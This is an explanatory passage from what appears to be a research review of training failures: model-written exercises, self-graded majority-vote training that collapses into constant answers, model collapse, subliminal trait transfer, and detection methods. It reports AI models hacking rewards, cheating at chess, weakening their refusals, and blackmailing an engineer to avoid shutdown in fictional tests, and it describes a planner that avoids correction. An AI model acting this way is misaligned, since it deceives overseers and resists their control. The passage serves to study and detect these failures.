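Across three recent models, the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their copies failed none. An automated search chose and rewrote the tests to find cases where the evolving agent failed and its copy didn't, so the zero partly reflects how the tests were selected. Across all the versions of the tests that the search tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the search still influenced which versions it included. Das and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an agent with its copy can link a failure to the updates as a whole, but not to one particular update.

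SEABench's agents never change their weights, so it doesn't show what caused the decline in the Absolute Zero models. Its paired design would also work for those models, with a second copy of each training on exercises written by people.

### Keeping the task-setter useful

Absolute Zero constrains the model that writes its exercises mainly by checking them with Python and telling the model to make them different from earlier ones. AgentGen uses fragments of text from many fields to inspire the model that invents its environments. This should make the tasks more varied, but the agent's safe rate still fell, so varied source material doesn't necessarily preserve refusals.

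Constraints matter more when no program can check the answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, train one model to write a question and a hint, and another to answer. The answering model first responds without the hint. The task-setter's main reward, δ, measures how much less likely that response becomes once the hint is available:

δ = average over the response's tokens of [log p(token without hint) − log p(token with hint)]

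If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is 0.69. Huang and colleagues intend δ to reward difficult questions with informative hints. They expected the task-setter to produce long-winded hints and repeated questions, so they subtract a penalty for each. A 500-character hint reduces the reward by 0.09, and a question that closely resembles a fifth of the batch reduces it by 0.2.

Neither penalty would catch a short hint such as "answer in French". The hint would produce a high δ by making an English response very unlikely, without supplying any missing knowledge. A later filter offers some protection by training the answering model only on the half of the examples with lower δ, but the task-setter would still have received its reward. G-Zero improved results on both open-ended instructions and competition maths, so if such loopholes arose, they didn't prevent useful learning. Other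 systems reward answers that match the model's own majority vote, which constrains the task-setter even less.

### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Varied exercises usually protect against goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced it. But *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a different unintended goal, *reward-seeking*, more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

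A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. About 100 of them can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all 1,000 can reinforce attention to the grader. With 100 kinds of task, only about 10 updates can reinforce the trick, and the number for attention to the grader doesn't change. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model, where enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even when it was made less likely at the start.

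Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework could help test the hypothesis about variety, but no such test on self-written exercises seems to have been published. It isn't obvious what such a test would show. Absolute Zero's exercises vary in content, but they all use Python, and the same program grades them. Chae and colleagues also found that the model's output became more predictable during training, so a task-setter may supply less variety than its instructions call for.

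Reward-seeking would be hard to notice in Absolute Zero, because a solver whose only goal is to pass Python's check behaves just like one whose goal is to be right. Researchers would need a test in which the two solvers behave differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed one for models trained with reinforcement learning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, although vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the same effect in an open model. Applying the test to two copies of a model, one trained on a narrow range of self-written exercises and the other on a wide range, would test the hypothesis directly.

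## Language models that grade their own answers

A Python interpreter can determine what a program outputs, but many questions have no such check. A maths problem, for example, needs someone to write down the correct answer. Some developers have the language model produce the answer key instead. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. This can work almost as well as a real answer key for hundreds of training updates, but some models then begin to give the same answer to every question.

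### How a vote becomes the target

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. Each update works like this:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 maths problems.
2. For each problem, a program takes the commonest final answer as the label.
3. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the average of the other 31, and less likely if it earned less.

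The method works when right answers agree with each other more often than mistakes do. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single attempt usually fails, but the right answer wins a vote among 32 attempts well over 90% of the time.

Now suppose the model still gives the right answer 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With 32 answers per vote, the wrong answer wins about 58% of the time and the right one about 34%, and the rest are ties. In a typical vote, the wrong answer might lead by 14 to 13, with the other five answers scattered. Each of the 14 then has an advantage of 1 − 13/31, or 0.58. Each of the 13 right answers has an advantage of −0.45, the same as the five scattered ones.

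Say that each update raises the odds of the winning answer by 22% and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. If the wrong answer keeps winning, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| After 1 update | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| After 5 updates | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| After 10 updates | 86% | 10% | 4% |

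The first update also raises the wrong answer's chance of winning the next vote from 58% to 77%. Each update changes how likely each answer is to become the next label, whereas a real answer key would give the same label however the model changed.

When the vote is this close, luck affects which answer becomes the favourite. If the right answer had won the first vote, the same update would have raised it to 45% and cut the wrong one to 41%.

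### From competition maths to "espionage"

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, separately on three sets of problems. On competition problems from outside the training data, its best accuracy was about twice what it had been before training. With two of the training sets, MATH and past papers from the American competition AIME, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

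The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers. By then, the model had trained once on little more than half of the problems. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving gradually. As accuracy fell, the reward the model assigned itself jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. Training penalized this divergence, but with a weight of only 0.001.

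After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some stray text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, the model wrote "espionage" and then answered 1. The correct answer is eight. On MATH, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 updates.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. By update 846, it was answering 0 to every question. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other attempts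 ended in 0 too.

A third group, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), found the same thing. In an example from their paper *Co-rewarding*, a model trained by majority vote correctly simplified a nested fraction to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then answered 0.

In the last two cases, the model could evidently still solve the problem. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not require that answer to follow from the reasoning.

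### Why the reward favours a constant answer

With a large number of votes, the average reward for a question equals the probability of the model's commonest answer. Training therefore raises

J(π) = average over questions x of max π(a|x)

where π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question x, and the maximum is over all answers. J can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 for any model that always gives the same answer to the same question. A model that solves every problem gets the maximum, and so does one that always says 1. Once all 32 answers agree, every advantage is 0, so the reward no longer pushes the model away from that answer even if it is wrong.

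This explains why a model can stay at a constant answer, but not why it gets there. A collapse requires a habit that spreads from one problem to others. If training on one problem had no effect on others, the model would settle on whichever answer leads the vote for each problem, and accuracy would level off at roughly the share of problems where that answer is right.

Shafayat and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on an answer to nearly every problem and accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the updates faded once the votes settled. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems with split votes. A habit of answering 1 raises agreement on all of them, and on hard problems it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

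*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a common component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should partly cancel out, but errors from a general tendency to guess small whole numbers would add up. According to the paper, the question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer and kept the labels fixed. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The correct labels no doubt helped, but fixed labels also differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers 0 would match very few of them.

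### Why easy problems delay it

If 29 of 32 answers to an easy problem agree, each of those 29 has an advantage of 0.10, compared with 0.58 in the 14-to-13 vote. Easy problems therefore change the model less, and the change is mostly in the right direction because the correct answer usually gets the most votes.

Shafayat and colleagues tested this by training only on the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by how often the original model got them right or, without using the true answers, by how often its answers agreed. With both selections, training ran for three passes without collapsing, which is about as many updates as one pass through the full set. Accuracy was roughly the same as when training with true answers on all of DAPO. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also avoided collapse on these problems.

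The self-assigned reward rose quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there. Shafayat and colleagues think this left too little training signal for the model to learn the constant answer, and warn that a longer run could still collapse.

### Which remedies know anything new?

A remedy can make training stable without making the labels more accurate. The table therefore shows separately whether each remedy adds evidence about which answers are correct and whether a constant answer could still earn the maximum reward.

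| Remedy | Result | New evidence about correctness? | Can a constant answer still earn the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early, using a small labelled set | Keeps accuracy close to its peak | Yes | Yes, but training stops first |
| Take labels from the frozen original model | Stable, with accuracy similar to self-rewarded training | No | No |
| Train on the easiest third, chosen by agreement | No collapse in three passes | No | Yes |
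| Check answers against a rephrased question | Stable on MATH, collapses on DAPO | No | Yes |
| Take labels from a slowly updated copy | Stable on both | No | Yes, if the copy learns it too |

Early stopping needs very few true answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same time. But these true answers only determine when to stop and don't correct any of the labels used in training, so the model can't improve beyond the peak.

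If a frozen copy of the original model produces the labels, they can't shift towards a constant answer, even if the model being trained does. But wrong labels are never corrected. If the wrong answer wins the vote in the 45-to-40 example, it remains the label throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues developed the last two remedies. In the first of these, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question. The model being trained answers both versions, and the winning answer to each becomes the label for the other. This can catch mistakes that depend on the wording. The rewording adds information about which questions mean the same thing, but not about which answer is right. A model that answers 0 to both versions still earns the full reward, so the method's collapse on DAPO isn't surprising.

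In the second method, a copy of the model supplies the labels. At the start of training, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each update, and by the end it moves only about 0.01%. The labels therefore hardly change if the model briefly swings towards giving the same answer every time. The copy could still follow a slower drift, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method over only a few hundred updates.

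They also combined the two methods. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
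| Both methods | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The majority-vote scores presumably come from before the collapse, since a model that answered 0 to everything couldn't solve 91.7% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Most of the self-graded models beat the one trained on true answers on GSM8K, but that model did clearly better on the three harder tests.

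The slowly updated copy also did better than a frozen one, which scored 88.4% on GSM8K and 51.7% on AMC. The updated copy's labels became more accurate during training, while the frozen copy's hardly improved. So a model that grades its own answers can improve its labels for a time without outside evidence. A plausible reason is that the model already has useful knowledge but applies it inconsistently. Practice on problems where the vote is right teaches it to apply that knowledge more reliably, including on problems where the vote used to be wrong.

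This depends on what the model knows to begin with. When Rahman and colleagues tried majority voting on several small models, only those specialised in maths made lasting gains. A Llama model got worse on the tests even as its reward rose. The researchers then trained the base version of that model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers, which gave it evidence about correctness before it began to grade itself. After this preparation, majority voting produced substantial gains, but not when the worked solutions left out the reasoning.

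### Newer ways to count the votes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey rewards that don't need a person to judge each answer. They distinguish rewards based on the model's own outputs, on a stored reference answer, and on an outcome in an environment, such as whether a program passes its tests. Majority voting belongs to the first group. So do most of the newer methods intended to stabilise it:

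- SCOPE uses the model's confidence in each reasoning step and takes votes within subgroups of answers.
- SCRL discards uncertain winners and also labels some answers as probably wrong.
- TTRL-Guard tries to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched.
- CoVo checks how consistently the intermediate steps support the final answer.
- EVOL-RL combines the vote with a reward for reasoning that differs from the model's other attempts.

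CoVo might penalise a model that works out 142 and then answers 0, because the steps don't support the answer. It would be less likely to do so if the reasoning also drifted towards 0. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that such safeguards can make a model less likely to reinforce its existing mistakes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

Another method, DistriTTRL, gives less weight to questions that produce very few distinct answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues introduced it in *From the Inside Out* (2026) after comparing training on majority-vote answers with training on true answers. Agreement among answers rose much faster with voting, but accuracy levelled off after about 125 updates, as agreement approached its maximum.

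DistriTTRL's penalty doesn't distinguish between a model that agrees with itself because it has solved a problem and one that has learned to repeat an answer. The gain over ordinary voting was small. Averaged over three tests, ordinary voting raised Qwen2.5-7B from 33.2% to 51.6%, and one version of DistriTTRL reached 53.3%. Using the true answers gave 78.7%, though this is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because all of these methods trained on the test questions themselves.

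The survey also describes a remedy that does add new evidence. SPELL trains a verifier alongside the model that answers questions. If the verifier learns only from its own majority votes, its errors can accumulate until it marks every response as correct. SPELL therefore includes some questions that a fixed rule can check, and uses the results to limit how the verifier changes. It is harder to establish whether this also keeps the verifier accurate on questions that no rule can check.

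### Did the goal drift?

Throughout training, an answer earned a reward if it matched the model's most common answer. Shafayat and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, which fits the definition used for the delivery robot. The developers wanted correct answers, but the reward measured agreement. Early in training, improving one usually improved the other. Later, the model learned to produce matching answers that didn't have to be correct, and its reward rose.

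The labels drifted, however. A sucrose question might have had 68.4 grams as its label early in training, but by update 846 it was 0. Someone who looked only at the labels could say the training target had changed, even though the rule that produced them was fixed.

The model's behaviour also changed. The goal "solve the problem" explained it well at first but not by the end. This could count as goal drift if another goal explained the later behaviour. "Agree with the other attempts" is a possible goal, but a model that always writes 0 may have no goal and be closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a device, which follows a fixed rule.

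An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could show the collapsed model a set of other attempts that all answer 7, reward it for matching them, and check its first response, before further training could teach it a new habit. If it switched to 7, it would make sense to say it was pursuing agreement. If it still wrote 0, a fixed habit would be the better explanation. None of the studies of collapse described here included this test.

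A developer can prevent or delay the collapse by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, but agreement on a wrong answer is still rewarded as much as agreement on the right one. To change that, the developer has to base the reward partly on evidence that doesn't come from the model's own answers.

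## Training on data written by earlier models

Training a model on text written by an earlier model is simpler than having it grade its own answers, which still provides a reward, even if it is flawed. Here there is no reward, and the new model learns to predict the text word by word, as it would with text written by people. Developers do this deliberately in *distillation*, where a *student* model learns to imitate the outputs of a *teacher*. They also do it by accident when they collect training text from the web, because some of it was written by earlier models.

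A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can lose abilities the teacher had or acquire traits nobody meant to teach, even though this training has no reward to hack.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose the delivery robot's office keeps 100 trip reports, and in one of them the tray stood on tile 6 instead of tile 10. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reports, which replace the old ones. The chance that none of the new reports mentions tile 6 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model's training data contains no such trip and the model can't write about one, so the loss is permanent.

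The chance that tile 6 has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Across many runs of the experiment, the average share of tile-6 reports would stay at 1%, because the reports would become more common in the few runs where they survived, averaging about 6% after ten rounds. Every run eventually settles on a single tile, which is tile 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and tile 6 in the other.

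*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process *model collapse*. Early on, a model loses rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. The only error in the trip reports comes from random sampling. Real networks also introduce error because a network may be unable to represent the original data exactly and training may not find the best fit.

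Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Later generations got worse at predicting the original articles. They produced more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

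Rare cases disappear more slowly when there is more data. With 10,000 trip reports, a case that makes up 1% of them is practically certain to survive the first round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that forgetting takes a long time in some simple distributions when the samples are large. But a case that occurs only once in 10,000 reports is about as likely to be lost as tile 6 was among 100.

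### Keeping the original data

If the office adds the new reports to the old ones instead of replacing them, the report about tile 6 never leaves the training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much this helps in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then the expected error of the nth model is

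- c × n if each round's data replace the last;
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate.

The sum for accumulated data never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the noise from round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the data and contributes the square of that fraction, 1/i², to the sum. After 100 rounds, the error is about 1.6 times the original if the data accumulate, compared with 100 times if each round's data replace the previous round's.

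Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small language models on children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose when each round's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories only slowed the rise, so the benefit of accumulating data didn't come just from having more of it. The result was less clear for a model that generates images of faces, whose error grew even with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement. That model also stopped drawing details such as glasses, which shows that keeping rare cases in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them.

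*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and shows that a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all its sources are stable. Distilling once from a fixed teacher is therefore much less risky than a long chain of distillations.

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This claim is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result if "collapse" means any lasting loss of quality, but not if it means an error that grows without limit.

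### Less variety is not a new goal

Model collapse reduces what a model can do or describe, so it is closer to a loss of skill than to goal drift. For example, a robot that has forgotten all but one way of delivering parcels may still have the goal of delivering them.

However, it can remove the evidence that distinguishes one goal from another. Without the report about tile 6, a robot trained on the rest could learn "go to tile 10" instead of "go to the tray", much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level.

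Average scores can hide such losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated which maths skills a Llama model had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weak ones got worse. A safety behaviour that a model rarely exhibits might weaken in the same way, though this example covered only school maths.

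### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can also acquire a preference from text that has nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment works like this:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for example with the instruction "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
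2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. This is the student.
5. A second student trains on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction.
6. The researchers ask both students to name their favourite animal.

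A student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for owls names owls as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher's trait was harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment successfully and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. The largest effects were striking. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the second student. But some animals became less popular after training on their own lists, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

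### Why the two models have to match

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its preference for owls equals a, and its tendency to write the number 7 equals a + b.

Training the teacher to like owls raises its weight a by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write 7, a + b, by 0.1. The student is trained only on the 7s. Gradient descent, the usual training method, matches the teacher's tendency by raising the student's a and b by 0.05 each, so the student also becomes fonder of owls by 0.05. If a student's tendency to write 7 were instead b − a, the same training would raise b and lower a, making that student less fond of owls.

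The general proof follows the same idea:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. A little training gives the teacher its trait and moves its weights by Δ.
2. This changes the teacher's outputs on the number task by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student's first training step reduces the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If the gap is measured by squared error, the step points along JᵀJΔ.
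4. The overlap between this step and Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals |JΔ|². A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the trait left the number outputs unchanged.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantees only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens after that step, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

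The student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition about 78% of the time, though the average overlap was tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the three outputs just as well. A KL penalty that kept the student close to its starting point early in training lowered accuracy only to 49%.

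The proof doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that has only received an instruction has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost nothing transferred. Preferences also didn't transfer for animals whose vector couldn't change the original model's answers, such as raccoons and frogs. The vector's side effects on numbers differ between models, so another model can't learn the preference from them.

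### A fragile effect that can carry complex traits

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training small matrices added to them. The *rank* sets the size of these matrices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to 50% at rank 32 but only to 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it with full fine-tuning in three models. Kitkana and Arora's digit network was trained without LoRA, however, so the basic mechanism doesn't depend on it.

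The prompt mattered as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with an opening instruction identifying it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 1% when tested with Qwen's standard instruction.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more complex traits can transfer too. One teacher had learned to count letters, and its student trained on answers to unrelated instructions. The students of two other teachers trained on lists of numbers. One of these teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and the other cheated in a chess environment where the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board.

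| Trait | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Tries to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The cheating result is the closest of these to goal drift, because the same model became much more likely to break the rules to win. It isn't clear whether the model gave more weight to winning or less to the rules.

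These experiments made transfer easier than usual. All of them used LoRA. For the French and chess results in the table, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text. With text alone, the French habit reached 17% at best and required 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The letter-counting skill did transfer through ordinary text, but not to a student built on a different model, Nemotron. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how much of this happens in commercial training. A company that trains a new version from the same base model on an older version's outputs would meet the main condition for transfer.

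A judge model can also pass a hidden trait to a student model through the scores it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, scored by a judge with a hidden preference. The student acquired the preference, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. Filtering the judge's writing would not prevent this transfer, because the student is never trained on that writing.

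### Stories that improved behaviour elsewhere

Training on model-written text can also spread good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In fictional tests, a model about to be shut down would sometimes blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown.

Researchers trained a model on documents and stories written by language models. The documents were about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories showed AIs behaving admirably but weren't about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

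Kutasov and colleagues also compared several sets of example responses on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
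| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though they were much less like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on examples that resembled the tests raised the test scores without a matching improvement elsewhere, which made the tests less useful as a warning.

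Claude Sonnet 4 improved by training on advice examples it had written itself. Unlike majority voting, this method used a standard that people had supplied. Claude revised each response using the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

The visible reasoning probably explains most of the improvement. But, much as in the owl experiment, Claude drafted the responses under an instruction that the researchers removed before training, so a hidden signal could have contributed. Training on similar advice from an unrelated model would help separate these explanations. Kutasov and colleagues caution that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

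### What inspecting the data can reveal

A loss of variety is the easiest problem to find before training. Developers can count how often rare cases appear in the new data and compare this with the original data, if they kept it. A reader can also see what a story or a piece of advice recommends, but not how broadly a model will generalize from it. For example, nobody reading stories about ordinary difficult conversations could have predicted how much training on them would lower the blackmail rate. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

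Subliminal traits are harder to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it picked the right one only 53% of the time. The signal may still be simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced teachers' lists with resampled ones that preserved some of their statistics, and these kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small models. A slight shift in which numbers appear may be almost undetectable in one list but still influence a student that trains on thousands.

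Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* looking at how the data would change a model, not just at the data itself. They found that the training gradients from a teacher's data correlate with the vector that gave the teacher its trait. This is promising, but an auditor wouldn't normally have that vector and would have to guess which traits to look for. It is easier to record which model wrote each dataset and whether the student shares that model's base.

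Developers have to test the trained model to find hidden traits. They would do the same after training on coding tasks the model wrote itself, which can look harmless even as the model's refusals decline. Comparing the model with a second student, trained on an unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts, shows which changes came from the trait. The tests should cover more than the trait developers suspect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together. They should also use both the opening instructions from training and new ones. Even these tests can miss a trait that needs a trigger. For example, the student that answered in French did so when a prompt included a female name, so tests without one would have found nothing unusual.

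## How drift and exploitation could be detected

Developers probably won't find a hidden preference by inspecting training data, but they can detect it by comparing two trained students. Similarly, in the other cases, a routine measurement looked normal or even improved, while a different one showed the failure or would have shown it.

| Case and failure | What revealed it, or would have | What looked normal |
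|---|---|---|
| Doom agent: its moves kept imagined monsters from shooting | Score in the real game | Score in the imagined game |
| Dreamer-style agents: the battle-game policy stopped fighting | Wins in real games | Imagined reward and, in other tests, ensemble disagreement |
| Robot policies: the video model drew missed grasps as successes | Success on the robot or in the target simulator | Success classifier and image quality |
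| Planning agents: a planner avoids correction (a thought experiment) | Its route when someone offers a correction | Its return under its current reward function |
| Self-play: KataGo overlooked an encirclement | An opponent trained to beat it | Games against itself and its own estimate of winning |
| Self-written exercises: refusals weakened | Safety questions asked during training | Coding and maths scores |
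| Self-graded answers: the model gave one answer to every question | Accuracy on problems with known answers | Agreement among its answers |
| Data from earlier models: the student acquired a hidden preference | Comparison with a student of an ordinary teacher | Content of the training data |

The measurements on the right mostly came from the agent itself, its world model or its training data, while those in the middle mostly needed something that training had not shaped, such as a real game or a correct answer. The division isn't strict, because when models that graded their own answers collapsed, a sudden jump in their self-assigned reward and KL divergence gave a warning without an answer key.

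### Comparing imagined and real returns

The most direct way to detect model exploitation is to run a policy in both the world model and the real environment, then compare the returns. A gap alone is weak evidence, since a model that predicts half of every true return still ranks policies correctly. A better warning sign is an imagined return that keeps rising during training while the real return levels off or falls.

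Real trials are the expensive part. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new version of a policy succeeds less often than the old one. For each version they need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

real trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets reflect how much the results of single trials vary. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives

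n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

Detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 trials per version, but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100. The studies of robot policies trained in video models typically ran 20 or 30 real trials per task. With 30 trials per version, engineers would miss a fall from 80% to 70% about 85% of the time.

Imagined trials are easy to run in large numbers, so checking a world model's forecast takes fewer real trials than comparing two policies. If the success rate is 80% over thousands of imagined trips but the true rate is 70%, about 140 real trips are enough to detect the difference with the same error rates.

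This comparison can't detect every failure. The delivery robot that jolts the tray earns the same reward in an accurate world model as in the corridor, so its returns match even though no parcel arrives. The returns also match for a robot that has learned "go to tile 10", as long as the tray stays there. Engineers would have to count delivered parcels to catch the first failure and move the tray to catch the second.

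### Warnings from inside the agent

Some warning signs need no extra trials. An agent with a world model and a value function can estimate the value of a state in several ways, as Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out. It can apply the value function directly. Or it can imagine k steps, add up the predicted rewards, and apply the value function only to the state it reaches:

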